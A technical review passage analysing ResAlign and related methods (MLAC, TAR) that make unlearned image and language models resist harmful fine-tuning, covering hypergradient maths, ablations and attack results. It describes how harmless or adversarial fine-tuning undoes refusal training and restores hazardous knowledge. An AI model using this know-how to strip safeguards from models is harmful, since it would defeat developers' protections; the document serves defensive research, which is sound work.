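Invented numbers make it easier to see what the combined objective rewards. Suppose that fine-tuning moves a model by a distance $d$ and that harm then equals

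$$h + \tfrac{1}{2}kd^2,$$

where $h$ is the harm before fine-tuning and $k$ the curvature, which determines how quickly harm climbs as the parameters move. Model A has very little harm but lies in a narrow valley. Model B has a little more harm and lies in a wide one. Model C is harmful and nothing changes it. The table takes $d = 0.1$ and leaves ordinary ability aside.

| Model | $h$ | $k$ | Harm before | Harm after | Regained harm |
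|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

A developer who minimises current harm chooses A, and one who minimises regained harm alone chooses C. The combined objective is $h$ plus β times the regained harm, which comes to 0.02 + 0.25β for A and 0.05 + 0.01β for B. These are equal at β = 0.125, and above that value the developer chooses B. The developer would choose C only if β exceeded 31.

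Which model is better depends on how far fine-tuning moves the parameters. With $d = 0.05$, harm after fine-tuning is 0.0825 for A and 0.0525 for B, and B is better overall only if β exceeds 0.5. When $d$ is below about 0.035, A is less harmful even after fine-tuning. Developers therefore have to guess how much training later users will do when they design the simulated runs. If they overestimate it, they accept extra harm on release for protection that is rarely needed.

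Two real methods show a similar trade-off. AdvUnlearn had a lower IP than ESD before fine-tuning on DiffusionDB and a higher one afterwards. If IP replaces L, ESD has the lower combined score when β exceeds about 0.39. The choice of simulated data can matter as much as the choice of β. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, AdvUnlearn still had the lower IP, so its combined score is lower at every β from 0 to 1.

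### From regained harm to flatness

In Proposition 1, Li and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the extra term should help. They use a short calculation to relate regained harm to the curvature of the harmful loss.

Write the fine-tuned parameters as $\theta_{\text{FT}} = \theta + \xi$, where ξ is the shift that fine-tuning causes. If the shift is small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the regained harm as

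$$L(\theta+\xi) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H \xi.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss at θ, and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the change in harm from the slope, and the second is the change from curvature. Model A's regained harm of 0.25 is an example of the second term with a single direction.

Next, treat the shift as random. Let $\xi = \sigma z$, where σ is the size of the shift and $z$ a random direction in a space of $n$ parameters. Li and colleagues assume that $z$ has two properties:

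$$\mathbb{E}[z] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = \tfrac{1}{n}I.$$

The first property means that shifts in opposite directions cancel out on average. The second means that the shift is isotropic (it has no preferred direction) and that its components are uncorrelated.

Averaging over $z$ removes the slope term, because $\mathbb{E}[g^\top \xi] = \sigma g^\top\mathbb{E}[z] = 0$. The curvature term contains the sum of all products $H_{ij}z_iz_j$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, the average of $z_iz_j$ is zero. When they are the same it is $1/n$, so only the diagonal entries of $H$ survive:

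$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L(\theta)] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H_{ii} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace of $H$, and dividing it by $n$ gives the average curvature over all directions. Li and colleagues treat the factor $\sigma^2/2n$ as a constant and conclude that minimising expected regained harm amounts to minimising the trace. On their reading, the extra term steers the model towards a flat region of the harmful loss, like model B's wide valley, where ordinary fine-tuning changes harm little.

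They add that older methods may fail because ordinary optimisers tend to settle in sharp minima, though the study they cite for this is specifically about training with large batches. They don't report the trace for ResAlign or any method they compare it with, so the experiments show that a model treated with ResAlign regains less harm, but not that flatness is the reason.

### Slopes and preferred directions

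The proof depends on the slope term averaging to zero, and real fine-tuning gives several reasons to doubt that it does. Suppose that unlearning has reached a minimum of the current-state objective. The gradients of its two terms must then balance, so $\nabla L = -\alpha\nabla R$. For a small shift ξ, the slope term is therefore

$$\nabla L^\top\xi = -\alpha\,\nabla R^\top\xi.$$

Any shift that lowers R brings the model's behaviour on harmless prompts closer to the original's, and raises harm by α times the drop in R. Training on ordinary pictures seems quite likely to cause such a shift if unlearning has slightly damaged the model's ability to draw them. Harm would then return even without curvature.

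The linear diffusion model of Suriyakumar and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the assumption of a random shift, because in that model every fine-tuning picture exerts the same push against the unlearning. Li and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that ResAlign simulates many datasets and configurations, but averaging over datasets cannot cancel a push that they all share.

A slope can outweigh a small curvature. If harm in model B also rose with a slope of 3 in the direction that fine-tuning takes, a shift of 0.1 would bring it to 0.36, although the curvature would still be only 2. The trace contains no information about the gradient, since a steep, straight slope has zero curvature everywhere. This weakens Li and colleagues' further use of the proposition, to suggest that flatness may explain why ResAlign holds up better than other methods when the fine-tuning data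 includes harmful pictures. They reason that the gradients of the harmful loss should be small in a flat region.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive almost the same formula but use it to argue the opposite point. They study why fine-tuning on harmless tasks undoes a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. Their formula uses the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. This matrix measures how much small parameter changes alter the model's probabilities for its answers, and it matches the curvature of the loss when the model already gives the desired answers perfectly. They too find that the expected damage from a random shift is proportional to the trace divided by the number of parameters. They present this as a null model, describing what would happen if fine-tuning had no structure, and argue that real fine-tuning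 systematically departs from it.

Safety seems to depend on very few directions in a model's parameter space. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safeguards collapse. Average curvature can be low even when a few such directions are sharply curved. If a model with 100 million parameters has a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and zero in all the others, its average curvature is only 0.0001, so a random shift does almost no damage. A shift of the same length along one of the ten directions does ten million times as much.

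It might seem that harmless fine-tuning would almost never find those directions. Springer and colleagues argue that it does, even if its first steps are at right angles to them, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path. The bend acts like a constant acceleration: after a training time $t$, the distance travelled in the sensitive directions is at least proportional to $\gamma t^2$, where γ measures how strongly the fine-tuning task bends the path towards them. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is at least proportional to

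$$\lambda\gamma^2t^4,$$

where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would multiply this bound by 16, which might explain why safeguards can seem intact for a while and then fail quickly. The result applies only early in training, and its simplest form assumes a model that begins with perfectly safe behaviour. An unlearned image generator probably doesn't meet that condition. If its harmful loss already slopes upwards in the direction of fine-tuning, harm can rise from the first step.

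### What a small trace can hide

Even for random shifts, a small trace does not mean a region is flat. The trace is the sum of the curvatures along $n$ perpendicular directions, so positive and negative values can cancel. A loss with a curvature of 50 in one direction and −50 in another has a trace of zero, yet moving 0.1 along the first direction raises harm by 0.25, as in model A. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They expect the simulated runs to keep the harmful gradients small at least in the directions those runs take. This is plausible, but it is a separate argument from the one about the trace.

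Minimising the trace also rewards values below zero. A negative trace means that random shifts reduce harm on average, and the original Stable Diffusion probably has one. Its training brought its denoising error on harmful pictures near a minimum, so most small shifts would increase that error and lower the harmful loss. Minimising the trace alone would therefore favour the original model over a flat, safe one, for the same reason that minimising regained harm does.

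Another gap in the argument is that it treats $\sigma^2/2n$ as constant. How far fine-tuning moves the parameters depends on where it starts, so σ depends on θ. The approximate regained harm is therefore a product of two quantities that can both change during unlearning. An optimiser can reduce it by making later fine-tuning move the model less, without flattening the harmful loss.

An experiment on refusal in language models gives a more direct reason to doubt that flatness at release is enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness separately for different parts of the network, using the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is roughly the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Safety training had reduced this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Yet after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused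 nearly all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them.

Two of their measurements suggest why. Curvature for safety was concentrated in a few directions. The largest eigenvalue in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the total over the leading 64, against 27% for a set of science questions. During fine-tuning, sharpness for safety in one component of the final layer also increased by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science questions. A Taylor expansion at the released parameters uses only the curvature at that point, so it can't account for sharpness that develops later.

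These results do not refute Proposition 1 for unlearned image generators, because Guo and colleagues studied refusal rather than unlearning. They compute their Fisher matrix from the gradients of the model's refusals. These gradients shrink as refusals become more probable, so part of the measured flattening may just mean that the model has learned to refuse confidently. The experiment does show that a model's safety can be very fragile despite a large drop in one common measure of sharpness.

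Li and colleagues call the proposition a qualitative explanation and accept that it may fail when fine-tuning moves the parameters far or when the shifts are not well behaved. The proposition reasonably describes one way the extra term could help, but neither the proof nor the experiments establish that ResAlign works that way.

The objective doesn't depend on the proposition, though, because a simulated run produces $L(\theta_{\text{FT}})$ by training the model. The result therefore includes the effects of slopes, preferred directions and bends in the path, which the random shift leaves out. If random shifts described fine-tuning well, a developer could seek flatness directly and skip the simulation. The more structure real fine-tuning has, the stronger the reason to simulate it, and the more closely the simulation needs to resemble what users do. ResAlign's simulated runs last at most 30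 steps, while the main tests last 200. If damage grows as steeply as Springer and colleagues calculate, a short run could end before most of the harm appears.

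## Computing the objective: simulated runs, their gradient and the results

To reduce harm after simulated fine-tuning, a developer needs the gradient of that harm with respect to the run's starting parameters, θ. This gradient is called the hypergradient.

### Differentiating through training

The chain rule splits the hypergradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{\text{FT}}) = J^\top g, \qquad J = \frac{\partial \theta_{\text{FT}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

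Here $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss at the fine-tuned parameters, and ordinary training software can compute it. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix showing how much each fine-tuned parameter changes in response to a small change in each starting parameter.

Each step of plain gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. A small nudge δ just before step $t$ also changes that gradient, by $H_t\delta$, where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After the step, the nudge has become $(I - \eta H_t)\delta$. Over $T$ steps these factors multiply:

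$$J = (I - \eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0).$$

In a model with one parameter, a constant curvature of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each fine-tuning step multiplies a small change to the starting parameter by 0.95, so about 60% of the change is left after ten steps. Fine-tuning undoes the rest because it pulls the parameter towards the same minimum wherever it starts. In a real model, the curvature varies by direction, so fine-tuning undoes some of the developer's changes and leaves others almost intact.

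For a model with a billion parameters, each $H_t$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. But the developer needs only the product of $H_t$ with a vector $v$, called a Hessian-vector product. Software can find this by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $v$ to get a single number, and differentiating that number. This takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

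### Unrolling and the first-order approximation

The most direct method is unrolling, which starts with $g$ and multiplies it by each factor in turn, from the last training step back to the first. This gives the exact hypergradient of the simulated run but requires keeping every step's intermediate results in memory. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, found that a four-layer network filled a 12 GB graphics card after about 16 steps. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues could unroll at most three steps on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Three steps poorly approximate a user's run, which may last for hundreds of steps.

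Long runs also weaken the gradient signal because, as Rajeswaran and colleagues point out, the end point depends less on the starting point as the number of steps grows. In the one-parameter example, only 0.6% of the nudge remains after 100 steps. This limits the whole approach to unlearning as well as unrolling, because if fine-tuning erased every trace of its starting point, no choice of θ could protect the model.

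The first-order approximation avoids second derivatives by replacing $J$ with the identity matrix, which assumes that fine-tuning preserves any small change to the starting parameters. The hypergradient is then $g$, so the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, computes the harmful gradient there and applies it to the original. This saves compute, but it treats changes that fine-tuning will undo the same as changes that will last.

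### The implicit gradient

ResAlign uses an implicit gradient, which accounts for curvature but needs only the end point of the simulated run. Rajeswaran and colleagues developed the method for meta-learning, where the aim is to find starting parameters from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Most of the calculation carries over to ResAlign, where the aim is to find starting parameters from which a model relearns harm slowly.

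Suppose that $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the value of $\theta'$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta' - \theta\|^2.$$

The first term is low when the model fits the new pictures, and the second penalises distance from the starting parameters. A larger constant γ weakens this penalty, so the model can move further. The lowest value of this sum, as a function of θ, is the Moreau envelope of the fine-tuning loss.

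At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) + \frac{1}{\gamma}(\theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta) = 0.$$

If this holds for every starting point, both sides can be differentiated with respect to θ. Writing $H$ for the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ gives

$$HJ + \frac{1}{\gamma}(J - I) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = (I + \gamma H)^{-1}.$$

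$H$ is symmetric, so $J$ is too, and the hypergradient $x = Jg$ solves the linear system

$$(I + \gamma H)\,x = g.$$

This calculation no longer includes the steps between θ and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, so the simulated run can be any length and use any optimiser without increasing the memory the calculation needs.

Inverting $I + \gamma H$ directly would again require an enormous matrix, so Li and colleagues use Richardson iteration. They rewrite the system as $x = g - \gamma Hx$, start from $x^{(0)} = 0$, and repeatedly insert the latest estimate on the right-hand side:

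$$x^{(k+1)} = g - \gamma H x^{(k)}.$$

Each iteration needs one Hessian-vector product. The first gives $g$, which is the first-order answer, and the later ones correct it for curvature.

With a single parameter, $H$ is a number. The table shows five iterations with γ = 1, the value used in ResAlign, for two curvatures.

| Iteration | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g$ | $g$ |
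| 2 | $0.5g$ | $-0.5g$ |
| 3 | $0.75g$ | $1.75g$ |
| 4 | $0.625g$ | $-1.625g$ |
| 5 | $0.6875g$ | $3.4375g$ |
| Exact solution | $0.667g$ | $0.4g$ |

When the curvature is 0.5, the estimates alternate above and below the exact solution and converge to it. The first-order estimate is 50% too large, and the fifth is about 3% too large. When the curvature is 1.5, each estimate is further from the exact solution than the last, and every second one has the wrong sign, so a developer who used it would increase harm.

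Each iteration multiplies the error by −γ times the curvature. The method converges only if that product is smaller than 1 in magnitude in every direction of parameter space, so a single sharply curved direction can prevent convergence. Lowering γ helps, but it also assumes that fine-tuning moves the model less. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that larger values of γ made the estimates more variable and the training less stable.

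Rajeswaran and colleagues instead solve the system with the conjugate gradient method, which adapts its steps to the matrix and can handle large positive curvature. In a linear regression problem for which they knew the exact gradient, two iterations left a small error and five removed it. However, any iterative solver adds its own errors. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) attributes the implicit method's lower numerical stability, compared with the first-order approximation, to these errors.

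### Whether the penalty describes a real run

Rajeswaran and colleagues include the distance penalty when they train on each task, so the end point nearly satisfies the equation above. Li and colleagues leave the penalty out of ResAlign's simulated runs so that the runs can use any fine-tuning loss, but they calculate the hypergradient as if it had been included. They argue that a diffusion model needs only small parameter changes to learn a new subject, so it stays near its starting point even without the penalty.

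The equation requires the model to stay nearby and also to move a distance equal to γ times the final gradient. If the gradient hardly changes during $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the model moves $\eta T$ times the gradient, so the matching value of γ is $\eta T$. ResAlign's highest simulated learning rate is $10^{-4}$ and its longest run has 30 steps, so $\eta T$ is at most 0.003, over 300 times smaller than the γ of 1 that ResAlign uses.

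With a curvature of 0.5, thirty such steps give an exact hypergradient of $0.9985g$. The first-order answer, $g$, is almost exactly right, whereas the implicit answer, $0.667g$, is a third too small. The first-order answer would be badly wrong only if the curvature were in the hundreds, where Richardson iteration with γ = 1 would diverge.

The implicit gradient looks more reasonable for Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a parameter with a steady gradient of $10^{-4}$ moves about $10^{-5}$ per step. After ten steps it has moved about $10^{-4}$, the size of its gradient, so γ = 1 is about right. ResAlign simulates both optimisers but uses one γ for all its runs. A developer could test the two approximations by comparing them with the exact hypergradient of a three-step run, which fits on an A100.

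An inaccurate hypergradient for the simulated run might still be useful. Multiplying by $(I + \gamma H)^{-1}$ shrinks the update in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves sharply upwards, and longer training would undo the developer's work in those directions. A γ that is too large for 30 steps may therefore suit the 200 steps of the main tests better. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how the method could work when its central assumption fits the simulated runs badly.

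### The two loops

ResAlign nests the simulated fine-tuning (the inner loop) inside the unlearning updates (the outer loop). One outer update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the harmful loss and of R, the penalty for lost ability, at the current parameters θ.
2. Draw some fine-tuning data and a configuration at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model with them.
4. Compute the harmful gradient at the copy's final parameters, then use Richardson iteration to estimate the hypergradient.
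5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $J$ estimates, and average them. (This $J$ is the number of simulated runs, not the Jacobian.)
6. Combine the average with the gradients from step 1, using the weights α and β, and update θ.

The copies serve only to supply gradients, and the next update starts again from the new θ.

Li and colleagues choose each configuration from these options:

- a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$;
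- 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps;
- the ordinary denoising loss, or a version with an extra term that preserves what the model already knows about the general class of subject;
- full fine-tuning or LoRA;
- plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam.

These make 96 combinations, from which they remove some that destabilise training, such as a high learning rate with many steps.

For the simulated data, Li and colleagues sampled 100 prompts and generated a picture for each. The prompts came from a pool drawn from DiffusionDB, NSFW-56k (a collection of sexually explicit prompts) and ResAlign's own harmful set. The simulation therefore includes harmful fine-tuning, although the main tests use harmless data. DiffusionDB also supplies one of the two test sets. Li and colleagues checked that no examples overlapped, but that test set still resembles the simulated data more than a new source would.

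### Harm before and after fine-tuning

The IP of ResAlign's model was 0.0014 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.0186 after 200 steps on DreamBench++ and to 0.0687 after 200 steps on DiffusionDB. Fine-tuning on DiffusionDB undid about 19% of ResAlign's original reduction in IP, whereas it undid at least 52% for each of the five methods in the main comparison.

Li and colleagues also tested IMMA and Meta-Unlearning, which simulate fine-tuning in some form, and RECE, RACE and Receler, which do not. RECE starts with UCE's formula-based edit, then repeatedly searches for other inputs that still evoke the concept and erases those too.

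| Method | IP before fine-tuning | IP after DreamBench++ | IP after DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | 0.0014 | 0.0186 | 0.0687 |
| RECE | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.116 |
| IMMA | – | 0.0752 | 0.1321 |
| Meta-Unlearning | – | 0.1128 | 0.1515 |
| Receler | 0.063 | 0.142 | 0.183 |
| RACE | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.217 |

ResAlign has the lowest IP in every column, but RECE comes much closer to it than ESD or AdvUnlearn do. On DiffusionDB, IP rose by 0.073 for RECE and 0.067 for ResAlign, so most of ResAlign's lead there comes from its lower starting point. On DreamBench++, IP rose by 0.031 for RECE and 0.017 for ResAlign, which is a clearer difference in resistance to fine-tuning.

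The size of ResAlign's lead over ESD also depends on the measure. Its IP on DiffusionDB is 69% lower than ESD's, but its unsafe score, measured on 200 other prompts, is only a third lower (0.0550 against 0.0817). The unsafe score therefore gives much less support to the idea that ResAlign has nearly solved the problem.

Combining ResAlign with the ESD loss instead of gradient ascent allows a comparison from similar starting points. This version began with an IP of 0.0610, close to ordinary ESD's 0.0677. Its IP rose to 0.0820 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 0.1182 after DiffusionDB, whereas ordinary ESD's rose to 0.1661 and 0.2209. The combined version thus regained about 79% less harm on the first dataset and 63% less on the second. This is good evidence that the simulated runs help, but Li and colleagues fine-tuned the combined version with LoRA and ordinary ESD with full fine-tuning,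 so part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning method.

They also applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, the larger SDXL and two popular community models. After LoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, their IPs were between 0.059 and 0.087, close to the result for version 1.4. The method therefore does not seem to depend on one particular model, but without results from rival methods on the same four models, it is unclear how much of the protection comes from simulation. The gains come with some loss of ordinary ability. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), an outside evaluation, reports lower scores for two ResAlign variants on most tests of composing a picture from several elements.

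### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues added the parts of ResAlign one at a time and fine-tuned each resulting model on DreamBench++ to see what each part contributes.

| Version | IP after fine-tuning | Drop from previous version |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated fine-tuning | 0.2266 | – |
| Hypergradient added | 0.1826 | 0.0440 |
| Varied data added | 0.0322 | 0.1504 |
| Varied configurations added | 0.0186 | 0.0136 |

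Varied data accounts for about 72% of the total drop, the hypergradient for 21% and varied configurations for 7%. Simulating fine-tuning without that variety still left the model with a higher IP than ordinary ESD in the same test. A developer who simulates only one kind of fine-tuning can therefore gain very little, even with a fairly sophisticated gradient.

The percentages depend on the order in which the parts were added. Varied data has no effect unless the objective includes a simulated run, so its 72% is due to the combination of the two. Varied configurations were added last, when little harm was left to remove, yet they cut the remaining IP by 42%. The content of the data may also matter as much as its variety, since the pool includes explicit pictures. An experiment with an equally varied but entirely harmless pool would separate the two effects.

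The number of simulated runs per update has a smaller effect. With one, three and five runs, the IP after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was 0.092, 0.068 and 0.054. Going from three runs to five reduced the IP by about 21%, compared with 26% for going from one to three, though Li and colleagues call the second gain marginal. Each extra run added seven or eight minutes to training, so five runs may be worthwhile for a developer who plans to release a model only once.

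### Implicit or first-order gradients

In early trials, Li and colleagues compared the implicit gradient with the first-order approximation. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the model trained with the implicit gradient had an IP of about 0.07, compared with about 0.16 for the approximation. Training took about 58 minutes with the implicit gradient and 50 with the approximation. The IP difference of 0.09 is unlikely to be noise, since IP fluctuates by at most about 0.03 between neighbouring values of β from 0.3 to 0.9. The improvement seems worth the eight extra minutes.

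The reason for ResAlign's improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. Li and colleagues attribute it to a more accurate hypergradient, but the calculation for plain gradient descent suggests that the first-order gradient can be more accurate. They also describe ResAlign as stable in experiments with γ between roughly 0 and 1, but as γ approaches zero, $(I + \gamma H)^{-1}$ approaches the identity matrix, and the implicit gradient becomes the first-order gradient. If harm really stays low near the bottom of that range, the first-order method should do almost as well, and it is hard to see why its IP would be more than twice as high.

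Evidence from meta-learning is also mixed on whether taking account of curvature helps. In their hardest test on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, Rajeswaran and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy for the first-order method, which ignores curvature, and 94.5% to 96.2% for two versions of the implicit method, which takes account of it. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, the figures were 48.1% and 49.0% to 49.3%, a difference too small to detect given margins of error of nearly two percentage points.

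The comparison with Meta-Unlearning does not show how much the implicit gradient helps either. Li and colleagues attribute Meta-Unlearning's higher IP partly to its use of the first-order approximation. But Gao and colleagues, who developed Meta-Unlearning, describe propagating gradients back through the fine-tuning step, which is unrolling. They use a "first-order approximation" only to analyse their objective. It expands the loss for a small step size, and the gradient of the expanded loss still contains second derivatives. The two methods also differ in their objectives and simulated data, which could also contribute to the gap in IP.

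### Computing cost

Simulated fine-tuning could be slow because every unlearning update involves several training runs. Li and colleagues measured the computing resources it uses, as shown below.

| Method | Training time (minutes) | Average GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 38.4 | 20.3 |
| ResAlign | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 210.3 | 29.4 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 725.4 | 35.7 |

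ResAlign takes about four times as long as ESD, but less than a third as long as AdvUnlearn, which does not simulate fine-tuning. For an image generator of this size, an hour of computing is a weak reason to prefer the current-state objective. Memory may be a greater obstacle, because ResAlign's use briefly rises to about 56 GB during the Hessian-vector products, more than double its average, and the developer's GPU must be large enough for that peak.

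## Other objectives that look past the current parameters

ResAlign's objective rewards a model whose harm rises little after simulated fine-tuning. Researchers have simulated fine-tuning for similar purposes since 2022, but with different aims. Some want the model to learn a harmful task no faster than an untrained model would, others want its predictions on hazardous text to stay close to random guesses after fine-tuning, and one group wants it to lose related harmless abilities as it regains harmful ones. These aims lead to different losses and different consequences for people who fine-tune a released model.

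### As costly as starting afresh

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues made an early proposal in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023, first circulated in 2022). They argued that developers should expect other people to obtain their models' weights sooner or later. Meta restricted access to its language model Llama, for example, but someone leaked it. Licences do little against people who ignore them, and anyone who has the code can delete a separate safety filter. The weights themselves should therefore provide a last line of defence.

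Henderson and colleagues call their aim task blocking. Fine-tuning the model for a harmful task should cost so much that an adversary would rather train a new model, while the released one stays useful for its intended tasks. They measure the adversary's advantage from having the weights as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_f M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_f M(f(\theta^r, D_n)).$$

Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $f$ a fine-tuning procedure, $M$ the performance it achieves and $\theta^r$ a set of random parameters. The maxima are there because an adversary can try many configurations and keep the best. Blocking succeeds when the difference is zero or less. An adversary can always discard the released weights and start from random ones, so a developer cannot expect to do better than zero against an adversary who knows this. Henderson and colleagues also define a version that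 measures computation instead of performance, but they tested only the one above.

This standard differs from low regained harm because it compares the fine-tuned model with an untrained one, not with its own earlier state. If the harmful task is easy, a perfectly blocked model can still do it well after fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues had this problem in an experiment where the harmful task was to identify a person's gender from a short professional biography. A randomly initialised model needed only ten examples to exceed 90% accuracy, presumably because the pronouns revealed the answer. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", so that a pretrained model would have a real advantage for the method to block.

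At each update, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps and measures the harmful loss during those steps. It then changes the starting parameters to raise the average of those losses and to lower the loss on a desired task. MLAC also trains the simulated adversary's output layer and learning rate to lower the harmful loss, so the model is trained against an adversary that improves.

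Raising the adversary's loss can fail to stop the adversary when there are only two possible answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but the adversary can get the right answers by reversing the model's. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the model's outputs before measuring the harmful loss. This correction helped only modestly in the experiment.

The model was BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and the desired task was to identify the person's profession. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, Henderson and colleagues simulated an adversary who tried 50 fine-tuning configurations, and they repeated the search six times with different data. They let the adversary choose its configuration on the evaluation data, an advantage a real adversary would not have. The blocked model still learned to identify gender almost exactly as slowly as a randomly initialised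 model, whatever the number of examples.

Adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information about gender from the model's current internal representation, had no apparent effect on what the adversary achieved. It is equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps and no correction for reversed answers. That correction made little difference, so the comparison is good evidence that the simulated fine-tuning provided MLAC's protection. Sixteen inner steps were enough, although the adversary could take up to 1,000.

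The experiment was a small demonstration with one harmful task and one desired task. The blocked model learned to classify professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on that task, so the result doesn't show whether users could fine-tune a blocked model for a new task. Henderson and colleagues left that question open.

### Keeping predictions uninformative throughout an attack

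In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues extended this approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The function attack(θ) gives the parameters after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures the attack's success. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss with a term that keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to their values before this training. Tamirisa and colleagues simulate attacks of 64 steps. They compute the gradient with a "straight-through" estimate, which treats the attack's total change to the parameters as a constant and so amounts to the first-order approximation.

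A separate 64-step run for every attack length would take too much computation, so TAR measures $L_{\text{TR}}$ at intervals along a single run, for example at every fourth step, and treats each point as an attack that stopped there. Even so, TAR's training used eight A100 GPUs, whereas ResAlign needs only one for its much smaller image model.

#### Cross-entropy and entropy

MLAC raises the adversary's loss. For a language model, this is the cross-entropy, −log $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of one). When Tamirisa and colleagues used this loss in the outer loop, cross-entropy rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low at later steps, so the adversary was hindered only briefly.

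One reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the outer loop averages over 16 points of an attack, a loss of 160 at the first point adds 10 to the average even if the attack succeeds completely by the second. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the version that Tamirisa and colleagues plotted capped the loss. The reversed answers in MLAC's two-way task suggest another reason. A model can reach a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, but to avoid the right token consistently, it must still contain information about which token is right. A few training steps might make that information usable again.

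TAR's outer loop instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability, and it then equals log $V$, which is about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. The outer loop cannot compensate for failure late in the attack with an enormous value at the start, so it has to keep entropy high at every point it measures.

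High entropy also blocks the adversary's objective, because the adversary needs the model to give the correct token a probability close to 1, which brings entropy close to zero. If every token has the same probability, the cross-entropy is log $V$ whichever token is correct, and the predictions contain no information about the answer. With this loss, Tamirisa and colleagues eventually obtained high entropy throughout the simulated attack.

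The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, and the cross-entropy never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack undid LLMU, the unlearning method of Yao and colleagues, in fewer than 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer attacks gave longer protection.

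#### Accuracy after attack

The main tests ran 24 or 26 different attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives each model's accuracy on the WMDP questions (25% by chance) before the attacks and its average accuracy after them. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge, before any attack.

| Domain and model | WMDP before attacks (%) | WMDP after attacks (%) | Retained subjects (%) |
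|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: undefended | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Biosecurity: RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Biosecurity: TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security: undefended | 47.8 | 47.8 | 68.2 |
| Chemical security: RMU | 27.5 | 46.0 | 67.6 |
| Chemical security: TAR | 28.4 | 27.1 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity: undefended | 46.4 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| Cybersecurity: RMU | 29.5 | 42.2 | 66.8 |
| Cybersecurity: TAR | 23.6 | 28.6 | 60.7 |

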